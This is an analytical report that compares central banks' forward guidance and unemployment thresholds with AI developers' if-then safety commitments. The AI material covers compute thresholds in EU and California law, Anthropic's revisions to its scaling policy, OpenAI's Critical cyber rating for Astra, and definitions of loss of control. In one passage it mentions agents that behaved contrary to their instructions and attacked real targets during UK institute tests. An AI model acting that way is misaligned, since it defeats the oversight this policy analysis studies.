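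x(t) = −[g(t) + g(t+1) + g(t+2) + …]

A rate cut expected in any future quarter raises output today as much as a cut made now. If the bank promises to cut the interest rate by one point for a single quarter five years from now, output rises by 1 per cent immediately and stays at that level for the five years. Inflation depends on the sum of all expected output gaps, so it rises more the further away the promised cut is. In this case, it rises about 21 times as much today as it would after a one-quarter cut made now.

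Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson called this the forward guidance puzzle, since nobody has observed anything like it. One explanation is that households do not behave as the models assume, because many cannot borrow against future income, others save in case they lose their jobs, and most pay little attention to central banks. If people gave next quarter's gap 90 per cent of its weight in the formula, the distant promise would raise output today by only 0.12 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Models also exaggerate the effect if they ignore the chance that rates would have stayed at zero anyway, because a promise has no effect if people already expected its result. Finally, the models assume everyone is certain that the bank will keep its word, which Kydland and Prescott give reason to doubt.

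### Unemployment thresholds, 2012–14

On 12 December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced the date in its forward guidance with economic conditions. It expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent and its forecast of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 per cent, provided that longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. Evans had proposed a similar rule in 2011, with thresholds of 7 and 3 per cent. With conditions instead of a date, people can work out for themselves that rates will rise sooner if the economy recovers early, and the bank does not have to go back on its guidance.

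Unemployment was 7.7 per cent when the Federal Reserve announced the thresholds, and it fell to 6.7 per cent within a year. But the unemployment rate also falls when people stop looking for work, and the share of adults in the labour force had dropped by nearly a percentage point. Inflation was only about 1 per cent, and officials did not think the economy was ready for higher interest rates. In December 2013 they added that the interest rate would probably stay near zero "well past" the time when unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent, and in March 2014 they dropped the 6.5 per cent threshold. They first raised the interest rate in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 per cent.

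The Bank of England ran into the same trouble more quickly. In August 2013, a month after Mark Carney became governor, it announced that it would not consider raising its rate from 0.5 per cent until unemployment fell to 7 per cent. It could abandon the commitment if its inflation forecast reached 2.5 per cent, if inflation expectations drifted, or if low rates threatened financial stability. Unemployment was 7.8 per cent, and the bank did not expect it to reach 7 per cent until the second half of 2016. Figures published in January 2014 put the unemployment rate at 7.1 per cent.

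British firms had hired far more people than the bank expected, but output per hour had hardly grown, and pay was rising by only about 1 per cent a year. The bank had chosen unemployment as a sign of spare capacity, but the link between the two had weakened. In February 2014 Carney replaced the threshold with a looser commitment to use up spare capacity and then raise rates gradually. Unemployment fell below 7 per cent that spring. After Carney hinted in June that rates might rise sooner than investors expected, Pat McFadden, a member of parliament, compared the bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". The bank did not raise rates until November 2017.

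Neither bank technically broke its promise, because each had said that reaching the threshold would only lead it to consider raising interest rates. But the threshold became less useful as guidance. Each bank had picked a single unemployment figure that people could follow in the news, and when unemployment approached it, the bank had to explain why the figure no longer meant what people had thought.

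### Australia's "2024"

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) made a forecast that the public took for a promise. In November 2020 it cut its rate to 0.1 per cent and announced that it would not raise it until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 per cent. It also said it did not expect to raise the rate for at least three years, which in February 2021 became "until 2024 at the earliest". The bank had committed to the inflation condition, and the date was its estimate of when the economy would meet that condition.

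Other decisions made the date look firmer than it was. The RBA was buying government bonds to hold the three-year yield at 0.1 per cent, and by 2021 the bond it targeted matured in April 2024. Removing the date from the guidance would have undermined the yield target. Banks offered fixed-rate mortgages at very low rates, and the share of new home loans at fixed rates rose to almost 45 per cent.

Inflation came in higher than expected in late 2021, and investors pushed the April 2024 bond's yield above the target. The RBA abandoned the target in November but still expected no rate rise before 2024. By March 2022 inflation was above 5 per cent. The bank raised its rate in May, at least twenty months earlier than it had forecast. Philip Lowe, the governor, apologised that November to people who had borrowed because of what the bank had said. By June 2023 the rate was 4.1 per cent.

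In its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, the Reserve Bank of Australia accepted that many people thought it had broken a promise and that its reputation had suffered considerably. It said the date in its guidance had drawn attention away from the conditions. Officials had considered describing the uncertainty more fully but feared that this would "muddy" the message. They had planned for outcomes worse than their forecast but had not said publicly what they would do if the economy did better.

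The review also describes a proxy failure like those of 2013. To explain what "sustainably" meant, Lowe said in March 2021 that wages would probably have to grow by more than 3 per cent a year. Many commentators concluded that the RBA had a wages target, and some thought it waited too long for evidence on wages while prices were already rising. The bank now thinks it should have referred only to inflation.

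During the pandemic, several other central banks gave guidance that combined conditions with an expected date. The Reserve Bank of Australia collected their statements, and the table compares them with what happened.

| Central bank | Signal about the first rate rise | Actual first rise |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Not before 2024 (February 2021) | May 2022 |
| Sweden | Some time in 2024 (November 2021) | April 2022 |
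| United States | After 2023, in the typical official's projection (early 2021) | March 2022 |
| Canada | In 2023 (October 2020), then the second half of 2022 (April 2021) | March 2022 |
| Euro area | Unlikely in 2022 (late 2021) | July 2022 |
| New Zealand | Not for at least a year (March 2020) | October 2021 |

New Zealand's central bank made the table's only firm commitment for a set period, and kept it. The period was short, and when it ended the bank tied its guidance to economic conditions instead. The forecasts for two or three years ahead were all wrong in the same direction, as one would expect after a shock that hit every country at once.

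### The Federal Reserve's conditions of 2020

The Federal Reserve's September 2020 promise caused a different problem, because officials kept it. They said they expected to hold the rate near zero until the economy reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2 per cent and was on course to exceed it moderately for some time. Inflation had mostly been below 2 per cent for a decade, and the promise was close to what Eggertsson and Woodford recommended.

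Under the 2012 guidance, officials could consider raising the rate as soon as either unemployment or forecast inflation crossed its threshold, but the 2020 guidance made them wait until every condition was met. Unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent in early 2021, so the old wording would have left them free to raise the rate before inflation took off. The new wording ruled out a rise while the job market still had room to improve, even if inflation was high. Officials had also promised to keep buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month until they saw "substantial further progress", and they intended to finish the purchases before raising the rate. The purchases ended in March 2022, the month of the first rise.

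Romer and Romer (2026), in *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era*, conclude that the episode strengthens the view that guidance can be "a barrier to reacting quickly to changed conditions". Officials also misjudged how long inflation would last, and it is hard to separate the effect of that error from the effect of guidance. New Zealand's central bank raised its rate seven months before the RBA, but inflation there still peaked at 7.3 per cent, against 7.8 per cent in Australia. This suggests that guidance delayed the response but was not the main reason for high inflation. The comparison is crude, since the two economies faced different energy and housing costs.

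### Warsh drops forward guidance

Kevin Warsh, a Federal Reserve governor during the 2008 crisis, became its chair in May 2026. At his first meeting in June, the Federal Open Market Committee kept its rate at 3.5 to 3.75 per cent and cut its statement from 341 words to 132 (Rugaber, 2026, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance*). The shorter statement left out wording that, according to Banking Dive, may have suggested that rate cuts were coming. Warsh said that some members supported the change because they thought guidance unsuitable at that moment, while others thought the bank should not give it at all (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*). He asked a task force to review the bank's communications and expected results by the end of the year.

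Warsh (2026) made his fullest case against forward guidance in *In Our Time*, his August speech at Jackson Hole. He argued that officials who half-commit themselves to future rates lose the freedom to make the right decision later, and he cited Romer and Romer on 2021. He also argued that when investors watch the Federal Reserve instead of the economy, prices merely reflect its own statements. If officials then use those prices to learn about the economy, each side is relying on the other for information. Warsh cited recent research by Eric Engstrom, which found that forecasters and markets move away too slowly from the committee's published rate projections, making their errors predictable.

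Warsh made an exception for emergencies. He said guidance was "essential" in 2008 but had outlived its purpose. EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) quotes him as saying in October that he did not believe in guidance "absent exigent circumstances, absent a crisis".

Others share some of these doubts. The New York Sun's *Warsh Finds Support From European Central Bank Leaders on Ending Forward Guidance* (2026) reports sympathy among the bank's leaders. Campbell's *Fed's Waller says forward guidance 'more art than science'* (2026) reports that Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, accepted less communication but did not want to abandon it entirely.

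### What the critics want instead

The first objection is that withholding guidance raises borrowing costs. The two-year government bond yield rose from 4.05 to 4.16 per cent after the June meeting. George Pearkes, a market strategist quoted by Rugaber, thought mortgage rates might be about a quarter of a point higher without guidance, which he called a modest effect. Derek Tang, an analyst cited in Daly (2026), *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, notes that investors may ask for higher returns for the extra uncertainty. But they may accept lower long-term rates if the bank becomes more credible on inflation.

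A more serious criticism comes from people who agree with Warsh about promises. David Andolfatto, an economist at the University of Miami, told Rugaber that the Federal Reserve could drop forward guidance but had to replace it with "a contingency plan", a description of how it would react to events, which economists call a reaction function. This commits the bank to a way of deciding but not to a particular decision, so it would not have tied the bank to low rates in 2021. Clark Center Forum's *Clearer communications* (2026) argues that Warsh cannot learn from bond prices until investors know how he will respond to the data they are pricing.

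At Jackson Hole, Warsh replied that nobody understands the economy well enough to write down a reliable reaction function, and that the factors that matter change over time. He offered principles instead, including a firm 2 per cent inflation target and a warning that inflation does not return to target by itself. The Clark Center Forum judged this an improvement. The reply is only partly convincing, because a central bank can explain which facts would change its mind without committing to a formula.

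Officials still used guidance after the committee stopped giving it. In November Waller said publicly that he favoured a quarter-point rise in December, and that officials should consider half a point if monthly core inflation was about 0.3 per cent or more. According to EconoTimes's summary of the October minutes, some members who wanted a rise were willing to wait if investors clearly understood that more rises were likely, and so were relying on guidance for some of the tightening.

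*Interrogating confusion at the Fed* (Sahm, 2026) gives an example of the resulting confusion. Tom Barkin, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, said in October that the committee had signalled a gradual approach in September. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, found no such signal in the September statement, press conference or minutes. She advises readers to follow the speeches of John Williams, the committee's vice chair, instead. Her main concern is accountability, since Congress gave the Fed its independence and expects it to explain its decisions in return. Adam Posen, head of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, similarly argued in Semafor's *Warsh’s hawkish turn meets its skeptics* that if officials decide at the last minute and leave no consistent record, outsiders can hardly tell whether they are learning from their mistakes.

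Warsh's exception for crises would also have allowed the guidance in his best example. The guidance that slowed the response in 2021 dates from September 2020, when US unemployment was above 8 per cent. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) introduced its own in the same emergency, so the exception would have allowed that too. Both caused problems a year later because they were still in force after the emergency had passed. The RBA would still consider strong guidance when rates are near zero, but with more flexibility and with scenarios for a faster recovery. It had better results with its bond-buying programme, where it committed itself to one short phase at a time and explained beforehand what would decide the next.

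A central bank that makes promises only in a crisis also needs people to believe them immediately. In 2012 Campbell and colleagues were optimistic that the Federal Reserve could make a commitment people would understand, because it had successfully signalled its intentions for many years. Warsh says a central bank earns belief by keeping prices stable. US inflation has been above target for more than five years, so the Federal Reserve cannot yet rely on a record of stable prices.

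## Thresholds and promises in AI safety

AI developers and lawmakers also say in advance what they will do, usually in the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". These are conditional promises, like the Federal Reserve's 2012 pledge to keep its rate near zero until unemployment had fallen far enough. Such promises go wrong when the indicator they depend on stops tracking what people care about, or when the promised action no longer looks sensible once the condition is met. Central banks had the advantage that a separate statistics office published the unemployment rate, whereas AI companies often measure the indicators for their own promises.

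The trigger for an AI developer's safety promise can be the compute used in training, a dangerous ability, or an estimate of risk. Compute is the easiest to measure but has the loosest connection to danger. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can observe it.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

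Neither law requires a developer to stop at the threshold. Crossing it brings testing and paperwork, which cost little compared with what a leading model earns, so governments and companies can easily keep this promise. The weak point is the indicator, training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan said that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years.

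If California counts operations as Kaplan does, most of those models are not "frontier models" under its law, and developers do not have to report on each new one. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably still catches most of them, but it will also go out of date. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and less than the European threshold soon afterwards. In 2014 unemployment fell below the central banks' thresholds before their economies were ready for higher rates. Compute thresholds have the opposite problem, because a dangerous model may never reach them.

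Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many weak models from developers with inefficient methods. The European Commission can change the threshold itself and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Developers know how much compute they have used, but outsiders have to estimate it, and Kaplan said that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator therefore needs records from the company or its cloud provider. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a regulator who wants to slow AI might do better to track a company's total research compute than the compute used for any one model.

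### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous microbes (Anthropic, 2023). A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

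Because a company can easily overshoot a threshold during training, Anthropic designed its tests to give early warning. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra compute, and it aimed to set the warning level at a sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the warning level at one test would be at most four times that level at the next, and its effective compute could still grow by half before it became dangerous.

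This precision lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It dropped the margin because nobody could predict it with confidence, and allowed six months between tests instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below.

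In May 2025 Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into force, including filters that block dangerous content, although it was unsure whether its newest models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. It did not have to pause. That month it also narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by insiders with regular access to the models. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that theft by an insider would hardly affect that danger.

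Anthropic had meanwhile widened the exception to its promise to pause. In 2023 it said it would loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed it to lower its required safeguards if any rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

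In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 and removed the general promise to pause. The latest edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. In it, the company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The table compares how three editions handle a case in which Anthropic lacks the safeguards a model requires.

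| Anthropic's position | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All its close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own requirements | No promise to delay |

The two promises in the last column cover only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the situation in the bottom row likely but says it has not yet arisen. Although the company dropped its promise to pause, it clarified in April that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It has since delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

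### Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: governments had been slow to act, a company could not build the strongest safeguards alone, and the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave unclear results. Anthropic noted that more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

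Part of the difficulty is that ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every available measure captures something related to AI capability but distinct from it, so equal steps on a test may not be equal steps in ability. A company can choose a more precise measure, but that measure may track the intended danger less closely.

In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic also dropped the old threshold's requirement to show that it had reduced the risk from models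 with harmful goals to an acceptable level.

Under the July edition, a model crosses the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubles the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic illustrates the second test with an industry that triples both its compute and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still triples, the efficiency of its methods must improve 27-fold.

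Suppose that a chip shortage stops compute from growing, while AI helps researchers improve their methods ninefold in a year instead of threefold. The total gain is still ninefold, so the threshold remains uncrossed, although progress in methods has doubled. Anthropic chose this reading deliberately because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and overall progress that is steady might remain so. But a company could automate much of its research before either test detected it.

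Some dangers have no threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that version 3 no longer mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had earlier kept under assessment. They suggest that the company may now doubt that such attacks could be catastrophic. Seven months later, OpenAI gave hacking its highest danger rating, the first ability to receive it.

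### For and against revising the promise

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders saw the rewrite as a broken promise and that some had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety commitments. Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep it. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

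The critics' case is strongest on timing. By February 2026 the policy had already benefited Anthropic and its cause. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. The company withdrew the promise before it had to give anything up to keep it, much as the central bank in Kydland and Prescott's model is tempted to break its promise once people have set their prices. Competition was also foreseeable. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to measure its models' risk against that of rival models, because doing so would encourage a "race to the bottom". Under the new policy it may take rivals' risks into account if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, approve.

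Anthropic defends the change by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of this argument. They prefer dropping the promise and explaining why, as Anthropic did, to keeping it and either falling behind or using the exception. Using the exception, they argue, would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They add that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

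The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that incentive should make its assessments more candid. But Williams and Freund concede that the change also loses a valuable warning. A pause by a leading company would have been a costly and therefore believable sign of danger, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk while defending a release will attract much less attention.

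Central banks' experience suggests that an institution can revise its guidance without losing credibility. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England dropped their unemployment thresholds when unemployment stopped indicating spare capacity, but they kept rates low, as they had said they would. Anthropic changed its indicators and also withdrew the promised pause. Its case is closer to Australia's, where the public heard a firmer promise than the central bank thought it had made. Williams and Freund say that many people believed the pause was binding despite the exception, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

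### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Critical rating

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four levels of danger from low to critical. It promised not to release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, and not to develop one further if it still scored "critical". In April 2025 it cut the scale to two levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

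The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2025 exception, but each company decides for itself whether its conditions are met.

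On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level. All of its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had rated High at most. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reports that Astra was paused about a month before its launch, after it triggered OpenAI's safety protocols. According to *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra에 대한 발표* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the model could find unknown flaws in a well-maintained browser and turn them into a working attack without step-by-step direction.

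OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical-rated model, that same week. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the launch as a celebration of what OpenAI called the era of artificial general intelligence. Two months later the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a form of Astra for security work (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds exploitable flaws, develops fixes, and is trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. OpenAI offers it through a programme for trusted defenders. In mid-November OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical.

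Both versions of the framework allowed a company with good enough safeguards to carry on after a "Critical" rating, though the word sounds to many readers like an order to stop. OpenAI had published its plans for Critical cyber abilities before it announced Astra's rating, and it appears to have released the model without using the clause about rivals. On the public record, it kept its promise. It also gave its own model the worst rating, even though it had a commercial reason not to.

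Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were adequate. The UK AI Security Institute said in December that its hardest test supported the Critical rating, but it had switched the safeguards off for that test. There is therefore independent evidence that the model reached the threshold, but the public mostly has to trust OpenAI that the safeguards it promised in response are sufficient. The speed of the release also shows that a threshold may do little to slow a developer that has prepared for it. That is how if-then commitments should work if the safeguards are good, but if they are not, the threshold has only given the company time to prepare its explanation for the release.

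### Risk thresholds

A threshold could be set on the risk itself, as in the AI Futures Project's cap of 1 per cent per company per month. This avoids choosing an indicator that later loses its meaning. A regulator would not need to know whether the danger comes from compute, hacking or automated research, because all of them count towards the total.

But people first have to agree on which events count. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found no consensus. In the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, the term implies that people have no clear way to regain control. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not include this condition. A US Senate bill covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would probably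 include the agents that attacked real targets during the UK institute's tests in July.

Stix and colleagues propose three grades: deviations that people can easily contain, "bounded" losses of control that are very damaging but containable, and "strict" losses of control that end in human extinction. Suppose assessors give a company a 3 per cent monthly chance of a bounded loss and a 0.2 per cent chance of a strict one. The company's risk is about three times a 1 per cent cap if bounded losses count, but only a fifth of the cap if they do not.

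Even with an agreed definition, it would take a long time to discover that an estimate was wrong. If the true risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a month, the chance of a year without one is 89 per cent, and if it is 3 per cent a month, the chance is 69 per cent. A year without catastrophe is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower risk, so it gives almost no reason to believe one assessor over another. By contrast, a central bank that misjudges the neutral interest rate will eventually see the error in inflation.

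The promise would also be hardest to keep when it mattered most. As models become more powerful, both their estimated risk and their value to the company rise, which gives assessors more incentive to find reasons to lower the risk estimate. Anthropic now relies on a loose risk threshold. It asks developers to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, instead of listing the controls that future models will need. It admits that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide.

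### Escape clauses, notice and outside checks

A rule can survive an exception, as the gold standard did in Britain. Britain stopped converting banknotes into gold in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed in 1821 at the old rate. In *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), the economists Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argued that people trusted the gold standard partly because they understood that governments would suspend it only in emergencies such as wars and then restore it. Everyone could see there was a war, and few thought the government had started it to escape its promise.

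The AI companies' exceptions have neither of these features. There will always be a careless rival, so the exceptions could apply indefinitely, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said when it would return to its original safeguards. Two companies with such clauses can also each cite the other to justify using them. A better clause would name a public event that triggers the exception, such as a rival's release of a model that an outside body has tested, and set an expiry date.

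Somebody other than the decision-maker could also judge whether the exception applies. The Bank of England's 2013 guidance left it to the Financial Policy Committee, which was separate from the committee that set interest rates, to judge whether low rates threatened financial stability. Anthropic's rule that the trust and the board must approve some decisions is a step in this direction, though both are part of the company's own governance.

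Companies could also give notice before they weaken a promise. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. In 2023 it promised to publish changes before making them, but the current policy lets it publish them on the day they take effect. If tighter rules applied immediately but looser ones only after, say, six months, a company could still correct its mistakes, but it could not drop a safeguard just before a new model required it. Central banks schedule some of their reviews for a similar reason. The Federal Reserve reviews its overall strategy about every five years, which keeps the review separate from any one decision on rates.

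Outside checks on companies' assessments have begun on a small scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Such a review is required only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report, though since April the trust may also request one. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work.

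### Putting the promise into law

Verification may not be enough to make a company admit that its model has crossed a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, a company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its model has crossed. If it says so, it must pause and lose 10. If it stays silent and outsiders later prove that the model had crossed, it loses 15 in fines and reputation. If outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of proving a crossing, the expected loss from silence is only 1.8. Even if they were certain to prove it, the expected loss would be 9, so the company would still stay silent.

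If a law makes the company's rivals pause as well, the company no longer falls behind them, and its loss from a pause drops to 3. It then does better to declare that it has crossed the threshold if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Inspection and a common rule work better together than either does alone, which supports Anthropic's claim that it cannot promise much by itself. It also means, as Williams and Freund argue, that Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

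Existing laws only partly constrain companies' safety promises. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it must not make materially false statements about whether it is following the framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law helps keep companies honest about their promises, but it lets them promise very little.

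A stricter law could set the safeguards themselves, or a regulator could adopt a rule it will have no reason to abandon, such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. Either would take the decision away from the company that stands to gain from a change. But legislatures revise numbers slowly. This is useful when a developer wants to escape a threshold that still makes sense, but harmful when the threshold has gone out of date, as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations apparently did within a year of SB 53 taking effect.

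## Telling the public about uncertain AI risk

The public hears estimates of how dangerous AI is, as well as companies' promises about what they will do to keep it safe. The estimates come from forecasters, company heads and researchers, who often mean different things by "risk". Central banks have spent thirty years trying to publish uncertain forecasts without misleading anyone, and they are still changing their methods.

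### How central banks show uncertainty

Since 1996 the Bank of England has drawn fan charts, which show a forecast as shaded bands that widen with time, with the darkest in the middle. The Bank expects the outcome to land in the darkest band 30 times in 100 and somewhere in the fan 90 times in 100. Suppose its inflation forecasts two years ahead typically miss by 1.5 points (one standard deviation). Around a forecast of 2 per cent, the darkest band would run from about 1.4 to 2.6 per cent and the whole fan from −0.5 to 4.5. Anyone can later check such charts against the outcomes. Out of 40 forecasts, about four outcomes should land outside the fan, and if ten do, the fan is too narrow.

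The Federal Reserve's version is the dot plot. Every three months, each policymaker marks the interest rate they think will be appropriate at the end of each of the next few years, and the bank publishes the marks without names. The spread of the dots measures disagreement, which is easy to mistake for uncertainty. If every official chose 3.5 per cent, the dots would show no spread even if each official thought 2.5 or 4.5 almost as likely. *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the bank may drop the plot as part of its retreat from guidance under Warsh.

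Publishing votes with reasons shows the public who disagreed and why. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted 8–1 to raise its rate to 4 per cent, with the ninth member preferring 4.25 per cent. Since November 2025 the minutes have included each member's explanation of their vote.

The Bank of England also publishes scenarios. The table gives three inflation paths from the November edition of its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), all of which assume that interest rates follow the path investors expected.

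| Path | Main assumption | End of 2027 (per cent) | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | Energy prices follow futures markets | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Adverse inflation | Oil about 30 per cent dearer than that, and wages and prices react more strongly | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Weaker demand | Households and firms cut back, so wages do not chase prices | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

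The Bank adds that it would need higher rates in the adverse scenario than in the central one, and lower rates if demand weakened. Readers learn how it would respond as well as what might happen, which is close to the contingency plan that Warsh's critics want from the Federal Reserve.

However, scenarios usually come without probabilities. In April 2026, with war disrupting energy supplies, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of its Monetary Policy Committee, objected in *Central reservations* (2026) to the idea that scenarios could replace a forecast. He argued that staff can build a scenario only by departing from some baseline, so "even if one takes out the central forecast, it is still there". Readers may also assume that the middle of three scenarios is the most likely. The worst April scenario used energy prices that options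 markets put at about the 95th percentile, so the three were far from equally likely. By July the Bank was publishing a central projection again.

### Bernanke's advice to the Bank of England

In July 2023, with British inflation still far above target, the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke to review the Bank's forecasting. The Bank of England (2024) published his review the following April and promised action on all 12 recommendations, which Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* reproduces in full. Bernanke wanted staff to identify and explain their significant errors. He advised the Monetary Policy Committee to publish scenarios, give the central forecast less prominence and abolish fan charts. He thought the charts had weak foundations and conveyed little information, and he wrote that they "receive little attention from the public".

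The Bank of England has followed most of the advice on communication but has kept the fan charts. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Bank will publish them "for now", with widths based only on past forecast errors. The committee used to tilt the fan towards the side it was more worried about, and now describes that worry in words. The widths leave out errors made during the pandemic, so the fan is narrower than it would be if they were included.

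The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) may be the most useful change, because outsiders cannot tell bad luck from a bad method without a published record of forecast errors. Following Bernanke's advice, it examines the Bank's past errors and their causes. According to Taylor, it traced much of the miss at the 2022 inflation peak to energy prices and other global factors that nobody had foreseen in August 2021. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had remained accurate by common benchmarks. Taylor is more critical of the forecasts made from early 2025 to early 2026, which erred repeatedly in one direction. He blames this partly on the method, which took investors' expected interest rates as given.

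In *The Bernanke Review*, King's College London's collection of economists' responses, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that guidance based on scenarios might make investors demand higher returns on British assets. Bernanke (2025) nevertheless proposed that the Federal Reserve publish a staff forecast with selected scenarios every quarter. The Fed now releases its staff's scenarios only after five years.

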